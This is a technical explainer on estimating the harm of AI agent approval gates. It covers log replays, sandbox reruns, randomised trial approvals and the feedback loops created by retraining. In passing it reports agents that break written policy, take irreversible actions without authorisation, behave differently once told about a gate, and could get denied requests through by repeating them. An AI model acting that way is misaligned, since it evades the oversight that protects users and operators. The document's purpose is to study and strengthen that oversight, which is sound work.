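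The second assumption is that the agent doesn't anticipate the gate, so it behaves as logged until the first block. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 400 tasks by mentioning the gate in the agent's instructions. The gate stopped 181 runs when the instructions mentioned it and 153 when they didn't. Replaying logs from agents that hadn't been told about the gate therefore underestimated the rate of stops by about 7 percentage points, because the new instructions changed the agent's behaviour before the gate blocked anything. Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 runs either way. The researchers caution that another change to the instructions might have had a similar effect, so the experiment doesn't prove that the agent was reacting to the gate.

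Agents under human review have often seen denials, and their instructions may describe the approval process. Their logs therefore show how they behave when they expect a person to approve or deny their actions. If the company tells an agent that an automatic gate has replaced the reviewer, the agent may behave differently as early as its first step.

The third assumption is the value of a stop, which the company has to declare because the log contains no stops. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped run as a failed task that causes no further harm. That may be too generous, since a half-finished change can break something, or the user may finish the job by hand and make the same mistake. In the test with 1,000 logged runs, the gate would have stopped 372 of them before any harm. If each of those led to harm later with probability p, the overall harm rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p. This would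 exceed 10% if p were above about 16%, which the log can't rule out.

### Two gates tested on 7,200 logged runs

The main experiment used an agent that carried out command-line tasks in a sandbox. A run counted as harmful if the agent ran a command that broke a written policy, for example by changing files outside the permitted folders. With every call allowed, 34.5% of the 7,200 logged runs were harmful. The researchers then considered two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent retry up to twice. Gate 1 would have blocked something in 14% of runs. Gate 2, which has a lower threshold, would have blocked something in 41%.

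The logging software had saved a copy of the sandbox before every step with a fairly high risk score. The researchers could therefore restore the sandbox to its state just before a block, refuse the call, and let the agent continue with the new gate in place.

The calculation for gate 2 goes as follows:

1. In 4,271 runs the new gate agrees with the log throughout. Of these, 387 did harm.
2. In 92 runs it first blocks the last permitted step, so the agent has no step left in which to retry. Of these, 23 had already done harm.
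3. The other 2,837 runs continue after the block. If all of them ended in harm, the rate would be (387 + 23 + 2,837) / 7,200, or 45.1%. If the agent did no harm after a refusal, only earlier harm would count and the rate would be 10.0%.
4. When the researchers reran these from the saved copies, 730 ended in harm. The rate is therefore (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8%.

They fixed the predictions for both gates before reading the results of live runs:

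| Method | Harm rate, gate 1 | Harm rate, gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Treat each refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Delete the blocked calls, keep the rest of the run | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live gate | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Both predictions from the reruns were within one percentage point of the live result. Treating a refusal as a stop gave rates 4.3 and 6.5 points too low, because it assumes the agent does nothing harmful afterwards. In about 420 of gate 2's reruns, the agent did harm only after a refusal. Ignoring the gate gave rates 5.7 and 17.9 points too high. Deleting the blocked calls came closer, but it keeps later steps that the agent chose after seeing the results of calls the gate would have blocked.

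These errors can change a decision. The researchers had agreed to approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that it kept harm to 25% or less and that the agent completed at least 37% of tasks. They couldn't determine this for either gate from the log alone. With the reruns, they approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, and the live runs led to the same decisions. If they had treated refusals as stops and taken the resulting figures at face value, they would have approved gate 1.

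The reruns took 15% as many agent calls as running both gates live on all the tasks, or 66% if the calls used to collect the original log are included. The method therefore saves most when a company has the log anyway. In all four comparisons that used reruns, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted. This may be chance, but a company close to its limit should allow for a small underestimate.

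### Fields that a replay needs

The timing of harm relative to the block matters as much as whether harm occurred. In the four-step example, a gate that stops the run at step 3 would prevent harm at step 4 but not at step 2. These two cases are indistinguishable if the log records only that the run did harm.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much weaker a safety guarantee becomes when the log omits the step at which harm occurred. On a log of 300 runs with a stopping gate, 12 runs still counted as harmful when the log included that step, which let the researchers certify, with 95% confidence, a harm rate of at most 6.4%. Without the timing, they had to count another 25 runs as possible harms, because the harm might have come before the stop, and the lowest upper bound they could certify was 15.9%. On a log of 1,000 runs, the two bounds were 5.1% and 11.1%, so collecting more runs of the same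 kind didn't close the gap. Researchers can sometimes recover the timing later. For an airline booking task, Zhao and colleagues recovered it for all 1,200 runs by rerunning an automatic checker on the logged calls.

The log must also record the inputs the gate uses, such as the risk scores, and exactly how each call ended. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sorts these endings into 13 classes. One class covers refusals by a person or a rule, another covers requests that closed before anyone answered, and a third covers calls whose result is unknown because the software crashed before recording it. Such a call may have run, so someone has to check before repeating it.

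A company needs saved copies only for steps that could be the first one a gate blocks. If the gate blocks every step that scores above some threshold, the first step it blocks must score higher than all earlier ones. In the four-step example, step 4 could not be the first step blocked, because step 3 had a higher score. The researchers saved 16,456 copies (441 gigabytes), but later calculated that 6,332 copies (173 gigabytes) would have been enough to estimate harm for any threshold in the range they considered.

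### Branching in simulated environments

Other researchers use saved states to obtain outcomes that no log contains. *Agents' Last Doubt* forced each permitted alternative in turn at 1,036 decision points in a simulated set of phone-like tools. The alternatives were up to four kinds of action: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task as usual. This produced 3,115 outcomes, roughly three per decision, whereas an ordinary log would have one.

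A controller trained on these outcomes chose the agent's next kind of action. On unfamiliar tasks, it raised the average benchmark score by 0.02 to 0.06, although the gain could have been due to chance for two of the three agents tested. It also led to more irreversible actions without the required authorisation, so the higher scores don't mean the agents became safer.

The labels were noisy because each came from a single continuation. When the researchers repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A company that reruns each denied action once would have the same problem. A single harmless rerun is weak evidence about that request, although single reruns of many denied actions can still give a good estimate of the average.

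Repeating a run can also change its outcome even if nobody changes the action, so Canale and Soulis (2026) added a control in *ReplayRCA*. They took 62 failed runs from a simulated back office, restored the exact state before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate. The control matters because restarting from a random step with the original action led to success 27.7% of the time. The best of 13 models that proposed replacements raised success by 51.3 points over the control, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable.

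For a denied action, the equivalent is to rerun the situation several times with the action approved and several times with it denied. The difference in harm is the effect of the approval. Without the runs with the action denied, we would attribute to the action harm that the agent would have done anyway.

Canale and Soulis also tested models that watched a run in progress and could replace one action before it did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success on the failing runs by 45.2 points when it was given the complete runs and told that they had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it had to decide during the run. Developers who use replays to choose a gate should therefore give it only the information it would have when making each decision.

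Reruns can also provide training data for a model that predicts the effects of actions impractical to rerun. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran several alternative code changes from the same restored state and recorded which other parts of the system broke. A model trained on the results predicted the broken parts with an F1 score of 0.571. (F1 combines the share of broken parts the model found with the share of its warnings that were right, and 1 is perfect.) Predicting them from the known dependencies between parts scored 0.431. That method was more accurate than the model where the dependency records were complete, but less accurate where they had gaps.

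### Harm that a sandbox doesn't show

A sandbox contains only what someone put into it, and several kinds of harm can fall outside.

Most obviously, a sandbox leaves out other people. If the company restored the staging database as it was on Tuesday and reran the denied rebuild, the table would come back a few minutes later and nothing would break. The actual harm would have been a spoiled demonstration, which the rerun wouldn't show because the sandbox has no customer watching. More generally, whatever the reviewer knew and the log left out is likely to be missing from the sandbox too, so reruns may miss the harm that led to the denial.

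A sandbox may also lack the live services that an action would affect. Su and colleagues point out that a code change can pass every test in its own repository and still break a service that depends on it. That change would appear harmless in a sandbox that holds only the repository. Remote services also make it hard to restore a consistent state. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the database updated.

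Their system also records how to reverse each supported change to a remote service, for example by keeping the original database rows. It then restores both sides together. Saving states added only 1–3% to the time for database and system administration tasks. But trying a dangerous change on a live database is still unsafe even if the change can be undone, because other people may use the altered data before anyone restores it. The company therefore needs a separate copy of the service to rerun denied actions.

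Even local restoration can be incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes tools that restore files but leave programs running, with file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. Zhao and colleagues checked only that the restored files matched. The starting state can also have a considerable effect on how often an agent breaks policy. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a second agent took over from a first one and broke the policy in 11.5% of runs. It did so in about 12% of runs when it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace, but in 17.8% when it started from a clean workspace.

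They also prove that the error imperfect restoration causes in the estimated overall harm rate is at most the error in the reruns multiplied by the share of runs that needed a rerun. For gate 2, 39% of runs continued after a block, so reruns that were off by 5 percentage points would shift the overall rate by no more than about 2 points.

Reruns also miss delayed harm, because they end when the agent finishes. If an action quietly disables a backup, the loss appears only when someone needs that backup. Zhao and colleagues avoided the wait by counting policy violations instead of consequences. A company can do the same, but it will then measure how often the agent breaks the rules, which may differ from how often it does damage.

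### Recovering the denied branches of a human approval log

The logs in *AGENT-RISK* came from a gate that let every call run, which is the best starting point for judging a stricter gate. A human approval log doesn't show what would have happened if the denied actions had run. If a new gate only adds denials, the company can still test it by replaying the log as described above. If the new gate would approve an action that a reviewer denied, the rest of the logged run shows only how the agent responded to the denial.

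Even when the gate and the reviewer both deny a request, the rest of the logged run may not match what the agent would have done under the gate. A reviewer might have written "not this afternoon", while the gate sends a standard refusal, and the agent may respond to the two differently.

If the software saves the state before the reviewer decides, the company can later recover part of what is missing from the logs. The permission prompt is a convenient time to save, because the agent is already waiting. For a denied request, the company can restore the saved state in an isolated copy, approve the action and let the agent continue, with the new gate deciding any further requests. This shows the action's direct effects and what the agent does next, but not how the original reviewer would have answered the later requests, since the reviewer never saw them.

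For older denials without a saved copy of the state, rerunning the recorded actions may rebuild it. Canale and Soulis did this and confirmed that every result matched the original exactly, but their environment was built to behave the same way each time. In a real project, the packages, data and connected services will often have changed since the denial.

The company can rerun a random sample of denied requests to estimate how many would have been harmful. For type B, approving everything is worthwhile only if that share is below 5.9%. The true share is 30%, but if the sandbox revealed only a third of the harm, the reruns would show about 10%. With 20 harmful results in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 15%. The company could still reject approving everything, but only narrowly, because the lower end of the interval is just above 5.9%.

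A low rate of harm in the reruns would be much harder to interpret. It could mean that the reviewers were too cautious, or that most of the harm would happen outside the sandbox. To check, the company can rerun the 36 approved type B actions known to have done harm. If the sandbox reproduces the harm in only a few cases, harmless reruns of denied requests are weak evidence that the requests were safe. If it reproduces the harm in most cases, the evidence is stronger but not conclusive, because the reviewers may have denied requests that were dangerous in a different way. The company can only find out about those by approving some in live use.

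## Approving some doubtful actions to learn their outcomes

A trial approval means approving an action that reviewers would normally deny, in order to learn its outcome. It provides evidence that no model of the existing log can supply. The log is consistent with either 24 or 180 harmful requests among the 600 denied ones of type B. If the company approves ten of those 600 at random, it should expect about three harms if 180 are harmful and probably none if 24 are. Three harms in ten would rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm rate of 5.9% or lower. At 5.9%, approving all of type B stops being worthwhile.

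Gathering the evidence can do harm. If the true rate is 30%, each trial is worth 1 − 21 × 0.3 = −5.3 units on average, so the ten trials would lose about 53 units. That loss represents real damage, such as three spoiled demonstrations. The company therefore has to decide which denied actions to try, how many to try, and when to stop.

### From apple tasting to bank loans

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this problem in the 1990s under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the toy problem behind the name. A learner in a packing plant tries to recognise bad apples by sight. It decides whether to taste each apple and learns the quality of only those it tastes. Approving an action corresponds to tasting an apple.

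Their solution was to take an ordinary learning method and randomly turn some of its rejections into acceptances, less often as time goes on. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses one of their algorithms to train a classifier that gets feedback only when it gives one of its two answers. It runs a separate tasting scheme for each kind of action, because some kinds were much more common than others. An approval log also needs separate schemes, since a single one would mostly reflect installs.

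Theorists have since worked out what a learner can achieve with such feedback. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a family of rules learnable if some method's expected regret (its mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the family), averaged over all cases, falls towards zero as cases accumulate. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that the learner doesn't have to randomise, at least for families that are learnable in the easiest standard setting with full feedback. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order of the cases, much as a company could choose which denied requests to try first. These guarantees concern long-run averages, so they are of little use to a company that can't tolerate many early mistakes.

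The bank-loan problem is a more recent name for much the same situation, with outcomes that may be partly random. A greedy lender grants only the loans its current model favours, then retrains on whether they were repaid. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* that this lender's wrong acceptances get corrected because the defaults enter the training data, but its wrong rejections never do because the applicants who would have repaid get no loan.

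Suppose a gate has approved 20 requests of a new kind whose true harm rate is 2%. There is a 33% chance that at least one did harm. If so, the gate would estimate a harm rate of at least 5%, above the break-even rate of 4.8%, and block all later requests of that kind. Blocked requests produce no outcomes, so the gate would get no new data to correct its estimate.

In *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove that this can happen even when the model has the right form and starts from a random sample. In their construction, one case in ten is of a special kind that shares no features with the others and is only slightly better to accept than to reject. With constant probability, the starting sample makes this kind look slightly worse than it is, and the greedy learner never accepts it again. The expected loss therefore grows in proportion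 to the number of cases.

Greedy learning sometimes does well. Jiang and colleagues mention a spam-filtering study by Sculley in which a greedy method did better than random tasting. Trials are worthwhile only where there is a real chance that the current rule is wrong.

### When an approval that loses money is worth making

Wei works out the best policy for a single kind of request with an unknown but fixed success rate. Let n be the number of outcomes seen so far, p̂ the estimated chance that an approved action is harmless, and c the break-even chance of 20/21. As before, γ discounts later rewards. The value of the best policy is then

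V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ × [p̂ × V(after a harmless result) + (1 − p̂) × V(after a harmful result)], 0 }

The term p̂ − c is the expected gain from this approval, the term in square brackets is the value of deciding better afterwards, and 0 is the value of denying. The policy approves whenever approving is worth more than 0, so it may approve a request even when p̂ − c is negative.

As a simplified example, suppose the company thinks a new kind of request is equally likely to be harmful 2% or 18% of the time. The average is 10%, so the first approval loses 1.1 units in expectation. But the company can approve requests until the first harm and then stop. With 250 requests to come, this gains about 29 units on average if the rate is 2% and loses about 15 if it is 18%, for an overall average gain of nearly 7. With only ten requests, it loses 4 units on average, because the possible gains are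 too small to offset the possible losses.

Wei proves that the policy becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. In terms of harm, it starts by approving kinds of action with an estimated harm rate somewhat above 4.8%, and the highest rate it accepts falls towards 4.8%. Early outcomes justify some expected loss because they can change the company's later decisions. If 1 of 10 approvals did harm, one more harmless result lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.1%. If 100 of 1,000 did harm, it lowers the estimate only to 9.99%, so the company would learn almost nothing from another approval at an expected loss. In Wei's numerical example, the value of the best policy after 100 outcomes was already close to its value with perfect knowledge.

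Once this policy starts denying a kind of request, it always will, because denied requests produce no outcomes that could change the estimate. Some safe kinds will be blocked through bad luck in their early outcomes. If later rewards count as much as present ones, the best policy never completely stops testing doubtful requests, because a lasting gain eventually outweighs any loss from testing. A company that expects to use its agents for years has reason to keep a small chance of approving these requests, especially since the harm rate may change when the agents change.

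The policy extends to several kinds of request. Wei (2021) shows in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* that when features take only a limited number of values, the best approach is to run one such policy for each value in parallel. In the invented log, that would mean separate policies for A, B and C.

### What randomised approvals add

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) show that a strict starting rule can lead to bad decisions later. They simulated a bank that profits if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank first lent only to people above a certain credit score, then trained a model on 10,000 sampled applicants and used the model to decide who got loans. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless no matter how much data the bank had collected. More lenient cut-offs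 could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

Retraining repeatedly may not help. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on its training data. If the rule is right about everyone it accepts, it makes no such errors, and the people it wrongly rejects stay rejected. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that retraining this way can't reach the best rule if the first rule is too strict.

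Their remedy is what they call an exploring policy, which deliberately creates overlap by giving every kind of case some chance of approval. The policy can always approve the cases that look good and give the others a small chance.

A learner can manage without random decisions if it deliberately approves doubtful cases, as Wei's policy and the nonrandom method proved to work for apple tasting both do. The rules that fail approve only what already looks good. Random decisions have the advantage that other people can later use the data to answer questions the learner wasn't designed for, because they know how each case entered the sample.

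### Three ways to choose the trials

| Method | Which denied requests run | What the company can estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random trials | The same random share of all denials | The harm rate among all denials, whatever the reviewers knew |
| Trials near the threshold | A random share of those just beyond the break-even risk | The harm rate within that band |
| Optimistic rule | Every request that might plausibly be safe enough | Which kinds to approve, if the risk model is right |

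Uniform random trials are the easiest to interpret but often lose the most. If the company tried 10% of its 1,300 denied requests, the 20 installs would gain about 12 units, the 60 type B requests would lose 318 and the 50 type C requests would lose 55. The net loss of 361 units is about 5% of what the reviewers' decisions earn. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, reports a much smaller loss. Raising the share of random decisions from zero to 8% reduced its average score by about 0.5%. Trials lose more in the invented log because one harmful action cancels the gains from 20 harmless ones.

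Limiting trials to cases near the approval threshold avoids approving the worst ones. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, set a second, lower bound on the score. Their method accepts everyone above the threshold, a random share of those between the threshold and the bound, and nobody below the bound. It adjusts the bound and the share as it learns. They prove that the method's estimates become correct for the whole population, but only if the scores follow a distribution with a single peak. The method relies on this assumption below the bound because it collects no data there.

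The method also needs scores that rank the denied requests sensibly. A model trained on approved requests has no data on type C, so it would place those requests inside or outside the band arbitrarily. Reviewers could draw the band better by marking each denial as "doubtful" or "certain". The company would then try only the doubtful ones, and the reviewers' hidden information would help keep the trials safe. The company would still learn nothing about the denials marked "certain".

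The optimistic method of Jiang and colleagues adds a bonus to each case's predicted value and accepts the case if the total clears the cut-off. The bonus is larger for cases unlike those already accepted, and it shrinks as results come in. In 33 of 40 comparisons on public datasets, this method had a lower cumulative loss than greedy learning and five simpler alternatives. One alternative added the same bonus to every case, so it accepted every case predicted to fall just below the cut-off, and its loss was often nearly as low.

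Pacchiano and colleagues adapt the idea to neural networks, where it is harder to calculate how uncertain a prediction is. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the accepted cases.
2. Pick a random subset of the new cases that this model would reject.
3. Add them to the training data as if they had turned out well, and train a second model.
4. Accept the cases that the second model favours.

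Adding a few invented successes changes the prediction when the existing data contain few similar cases, but not when they contain many that went badly. The second model was three to five times as likely to accept a case that should have been accepted as one that should have been rejected. On three datasets, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better.

However, optimism is risky for approval decisions. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that a bad acceptance loses no more than a good one gains, and that results are known immediately. Nobody has ever approved a type C request, so uncertainty about them is as large as it can be, and an optimistic rule would start by approving them all. If leaks take months to discover, all 500 requests could run before the first bad result is known, for an expected loss of 550 units. An optimistic rule also produces no random sample, so reweighting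 can't correct its data if the risk model is wrong.

The company can limit the harm in each period, whichever method it chooses. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, criticise methods that start by approving everything, because few lenders would accept huge losses in the first years. Their own method explores a little in every round and caps the expected share of bad results among everything approved. In the invented log, reviewers approved 8,700 requests with a harm rate of 0.86%. If the company set a cap of 1% and assumed that 18% of trial approvals would do harm, it could make about 70 of them.

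### A budget for type C

Suppose the company starts recording recipients and finds that half of the 500 type C requests send data to its own addresses on outside services, and half to unfamiliar addresses. Suppose also that 2% of the first group and 18% of the second are harmful, but the company doesn't know these rates. Approving all 250 requests to its own addresses would earn 250 × (1 − 21 × 0.02) = 145 units a period.

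The company will approve a group permanently only if it can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below the break-even rate of 1/21, or 4.76%. If n trials in a row are harmless, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 4.79% after 61 trials and 4.72% after 62, so the company needs 62 harmless trials in a row.

The dangerous group would pass the test only about once in 200,000 attempts. But the safe group passes only 0.98^62 = 29% of the time, because 2% of its requests do harm and a run of 62 usually includes at least one of them. If the company runs all 62 trials on the unfamiliar addresses, it expects to lose 62 × 2.78 = 172 units, which is more than it gains in a full period from approving the safe group.

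The company can do much better by changing when it stops. After the first harm, a group can no longer pass, so there is no reason to continue. It can also allow for a few harms in a longer test, as long as it fixes the rule in advance:

| Rule | Safe group passes | Expected result, safe group | Expected result, dangerous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 62, pass if none do harm | 29% | +36 | −172 |
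| Stop at the first harm, pass after 62 | 29% | +21 | −15 |
| Stop at the second harm, pass after 98 | 41% | +42 | −31 |
| Stop at the seventh harm, pass after 250 | 76% | +138 | −108 |

Stopping at the first harm cuts the loss on the dangerous group from 172 units to 15, because the first harm comes after about six trials on average. The longest test still loses less than the original one and passes the safe group far more often. Showing that a kind of request is dangerous takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe, so a company with a limited budget should use rules that stop a test early when it goes badly.

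All of these rules require more evidence than a policy that maximises expected earnings. If the company had known that each group's rate was equally likely to be 2% or 18%, nine harmless trials in a row would have made the tenth approval profitable on average. The stricter rules make sense when a mistaken permanent approval would be hard to notice or reverse.

Splitting type C requests by recipient matters as much as the statistics. Of all type C requests, 10% are harmful, so 62 random trials would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of all being harmless. Without the split, the 250 requests to the company's own addresses would almost certainly stay blocked.

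### Recording the trial probability

In the simplest design, reviewers decide as usual. When they deny a request that is eligible for a trial, software approves it anyway with a fixed probability and records that probability. In the analysis, each request that a reviewer approved gets a weight of 1, and each denied request that the software approved gets a weight of 1 divided by the recorded probability.

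With a trial probability of 10%, about 60 of the 600 denied type B requests would run and about 18 would do harm. Each trial stands for ten denied requests, so the estimated number of harmful requests is 36 + 18 × 10 = 216, and the estimated harm rate is 14.4%, which is correct. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 19%. The estimate doesn't depend on ignorable selection, because the software chooses trials at random, independently of any hidden information the reviewers used in their denials.

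This works only if the log marks which approvals were trials. An analyst who pooled all 960 approved type B requests would find 54 harms, or 5.6%, and that estimate would still have the original bias.

Very small trial probabilities make the weights large again. At 1%, only about six type B requests would run, each with a weight of 100, so a single harm would raise the estimated rate by 6.7 percentage points.

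A few details can ruin the data or the safety of the scheme:

- The software should make one draw per distinct action, not per request. An agent that repeats a denied request ten times would otherwise have a 65% chance of getting it through at a trial probability of 10%.
- If the probability changes over time, the log needs the value that applied to each draw, including the draws that didn't lead to a trial.
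- If someone can veto a trial, the log should record the veto. The estimate then covers only the denials that nobody would have vetoed, and the vetoed ones may be the most dangerous.
- Reviewers shouldn't know in advance which denials the software will override. Kilbertus and colleagues note that a fixed scheme, such as approving every nth case, can replace random draws, but people could learn to predict it.

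### Actions that are unsuitable for trials

These calculations treat every harm as a loss of 20 units. That is reasonable for a broken table that someone can restore, but not for an action that could destroy the only copy of a customer's records or release a password. Some losses can't be made up by any later profit, so the company should exclude actions that risk them from trials, even when their outcomes would be useful to know.

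Small trials are also unlikely to catch rare disasters. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to the company's own addresses caused a loss of 5,000 units. These losses alone would average 5 units per request, far more than the requests earn, yet there is a 94% chance that none would occur in 62 trials. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, the company would need 2,995 trials without such a loss, which would take 12 periods at 250 requests a period.

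Trials may harm people who don't benefit from what is learned. If a trial sends customers' data to an unfamiliar address, the company gains evidence by putting its customers at risk. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by coin toss, and say that random decisions in criminal justice need wider debate. Wei raises the milder concern that people who arrive early face a more lenient rule than those who arrive later. For agents, a reasonable minimum is to restrict trials to actions that could harm only the company itself or people who have agreed to the risk.

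By that standard, the company should approve some doubtful requests to send files to its own addresses and keep blocking those to unfamiliar ones. It controls the recipients at its own addresses, so it could delete a file sent there by mistake. It wouldn't learn exactly how often sending files to unfamiliar addresses causes harm, but it doesn't need an exact rate to keep blocking those requests.

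### Cheaper evidence

Many actions have a smaller or reversible version. Yang and colleagues describe a bank that offers a micro-loan to an applicant it would refuse a large one, and an employer that offers an internship before a permanent job. An agent could similarly move files to a quarantine folder instead of deleting them, hold an email for an hour before sending it, or export ten rows instead of the whole table. The results are less reliable, since someone who repays a micro-loan may still default on a larger one, and ten exported rows may be harmless when the full table wouldn't be. Yang and colleagues find that learning is slower with such intermediate actions, but under certain conditions it also costs less. (Sandbox reruns cost less still, but they miss harm outside the sandbox.)

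Releasing trials in stages limits the damage when harm takes time to appear. Suppose leaks to unfamiliar addresses come to light after four weeks. If the company ran all 62 trials in the first week, it would lose an expected 172 units. If it ran five a week and stopped when it heard of the first leak, it would have run about 26 trials and would lose an expected 71 units or so.

A second reviewer can make trials safer by screening them. When strict reviewers deny type B requests in the earlier example, 23% of the denied requests are harmful, so a random trial loses 3.9 units on average. If the company tries only the denied requests that a lenient reviewer would approve, 10% are harmful and the average loss is 1.1 units. The results then apply only to requests on which the two reviewers disagree, but a rule change is probably most worth considering for those requests.

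Sometimes the outcome of a denied case can be observed without approving it. Kamat (2026), in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, studied an automated trading system that rejects most of the crypto tokens it considers. A rejected token still has a market price, so a second program can record what happens to it. Over nearly nine days in April 2026, the system rejected 457 tokens a total of 2,997 times, and Kamat could match 1,455 of those rejections (48.55%) to later prices.

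Even this direct evidence was systematically incomplete, with later prices recorded for 33% to 72% of rejections, depending on which of the system's seven filters made them. In an October 2026 correction, Kamat traced the gaps to the tracking program, which started late and missed the first 731 rejections. It also kept only one record per token, so a new rejection of the same token ended the follow-up of the previous one. Kamat also notes that the recorded price isn't what a trade would have earned, because buying the token would have moved the price.

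Later events sometimes give evidence of what a denied agent action would have done. A developer may run the denied command by hand, another team may make the same change, or a security bulletin may report that the package an agent wanted to install was malicious. The bulletin is strong evidence because the package was malicious whether or not the agent installed it. The result of a developer's run or an agent's later retry is weaker evidence because conditions may have changed since the denial. A company that collects such evidence should start tracking before the first denial, follow each denial separately even when the agent repeats the request, and report the share of denials it could follow for each type of action.

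## How retraining preserves reviewers' mistakes

A company will retrain its gate from time to time because its agents and projects change. By then, the gate's decisions have determined which actions ran, and so which outcomes the log contains. The developers train a new gate on those outcomes, and the new gate's decisions determine what the next one can learn. Retraining this way corrects some mistakes within one round but can preserve others indefinitely.

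### Two rounds on type B

Suppose the company trains its first gate on the type B requests that reviewers approved, and that 1,500 similar requests arrive in each later period.

1. The first gate estimates a harm rate of 4%, below the break-even rate of 4.8%, so it approves all 1,500 requests. Of these, 216 do harm.
2. The company notices the harm and retrains on the new outcomes. The second gate estimates a harm rate of 14.4% and denies every type B request. (Adding the reviewers' 900 approvals to the data would lower the estimate to 10.5%, which leads to the same decision.)
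3. No type B action runs, so the third gate has no new outcomes to learn from. It denies all type B requests too, as will every later gate.

| Who decides | Type B approved | Harmful | Value per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 900 | 36 | 144 |
| First gate | 1,500 | 216 | −3,036 |
| Second and later gates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second gate's estimate is correct, and denying everything is the best policy given the recorded features. But the company loses the 144 units that the reviewers earned by using information such as the demonstration schedule. Adding the schedule to the features now would not be enough, because the old approvals lack it and the new requests, all denied, have no outcomes.

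A gate trained to predict the reviewer's decision can instead get stuck approving requests. Since reviewers approved 60% of type B requests, the gate approves all of them. If the company then adds the gate's approvals to the training data as though a person had made them, the approval rate in that data rises to 80% after one period. The reviewers' 600 denials become a smaller share of the data with each period.

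### Why wrong denials last longer than wrong approvals

Suppose customer demonstrations move to a separate database, and the harm rate for type B falls to 2%. Approving all 1,500 requests would now earn 870 units a period, but the gate would keep denying them. If installs became dangerous instead, with a harm rate of 6%, the gate would at first approve all 8,000. The losses would be large, but the company could learn from about 480 harmful outcomes. As with the greedy lender in the bank-loan problem, the company can correct wrong approvals once someone notices the harm, but it gets no such evidence when a denial is wrong.

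*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) gives a formula for a similar asymmetry in software that improves itself by trying changes and keeping those that score well. Suppose a new option is better than the current one by Δ. Its first trial has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the comparison is unfair because the current option's score is too high by ω. The software drops the new option if it looks worse, and reconsiders a dropped option with probability ρ. The chance of losing the better option for good is

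Φ((ω − Δ) / σ) × (1 − ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ is half of σ, ω is zero and the software never reconsiders, this chance is 31%. It rises to 50% if the current option's score is too high by the same amount as Δ. A gate's score can be too high in this way when the company has missed some of the harm it let through.

The formula's assumptions also imply that when Δ is half of σ and ω is zero, the dropped options appear 0.64σ worse than the current one on average, although they are actually 0.5σ better. The software gets no further evidence about them, but it continues to try the options it keeps, and those trials can correct early results that were good by luck.

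*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) studies the same problem in lending. It calls a group censored if every later model denies it, so that nobody ever observes its outcomes unless someone intervenes. The denials may be right, but the data can't show whether they are. The paper describes four ways this can start, each of which has an equivalent in approval logs:

- The starting data leave out part of the population, as the approved requests leave out type C.
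- Outcomes contain recording errors. In one example, 70 of 100 applicants would repay, but errors make it look as if only 42 would, and a lender with a 50% cut-off refuses them all. False reports of harm could do the same to a safe kind of action.
- A lender tightens its rules once, perhaps in a recession, and later models never recover the excluded applicants. A company might do this after a bad incident.
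- The cases or their recorded features change. For example, applicants may no longer have to say whether they own a home, so good applicants look riskier than they are.

The researchers simulated a lender that retrained its model each period on the applicants it had accepted. The initial data contained no good borrowers from one group. In the settings for which the paper's discussion gives figures, later models approved between 0% and 0.4% of that group, compared with 58.6% to 65.5% when the models had complete outcomes. Retraining alone did not fix the problem in any of the eight simulated settings.

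### Harm that nobody notices

Retraining corrected the first gate's mistake only because the company noticed the harm. If the company had noticed only a quarter of the 216 harms, the log would contain 54, a harm rate of 3.6%, and the retrained gate would keep approving every type B request. According to the log, the gate would earn 366 units a period, but it would actually lose 3,036.

As long as the company notices fewer than about one-third of the type B harms, the recorded rate stays below 4.8% and each round of retraining seems to confirm the decision.

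A blind spot is a kind of action that reviewers regularly misjudge without finding out. Blind spots are most likely where the harm is slow to appear or falls on someone who doesn't know that an agent caused it. A harmless kind of action that reviewers always deny can also be a blind spot.

### Actions that the agent stops proposing

An agent trained to avoid denials may stop proposing an action, as Yu's agents did with some permitted tools. The log then gets no new rows for that action, not even denied ones.

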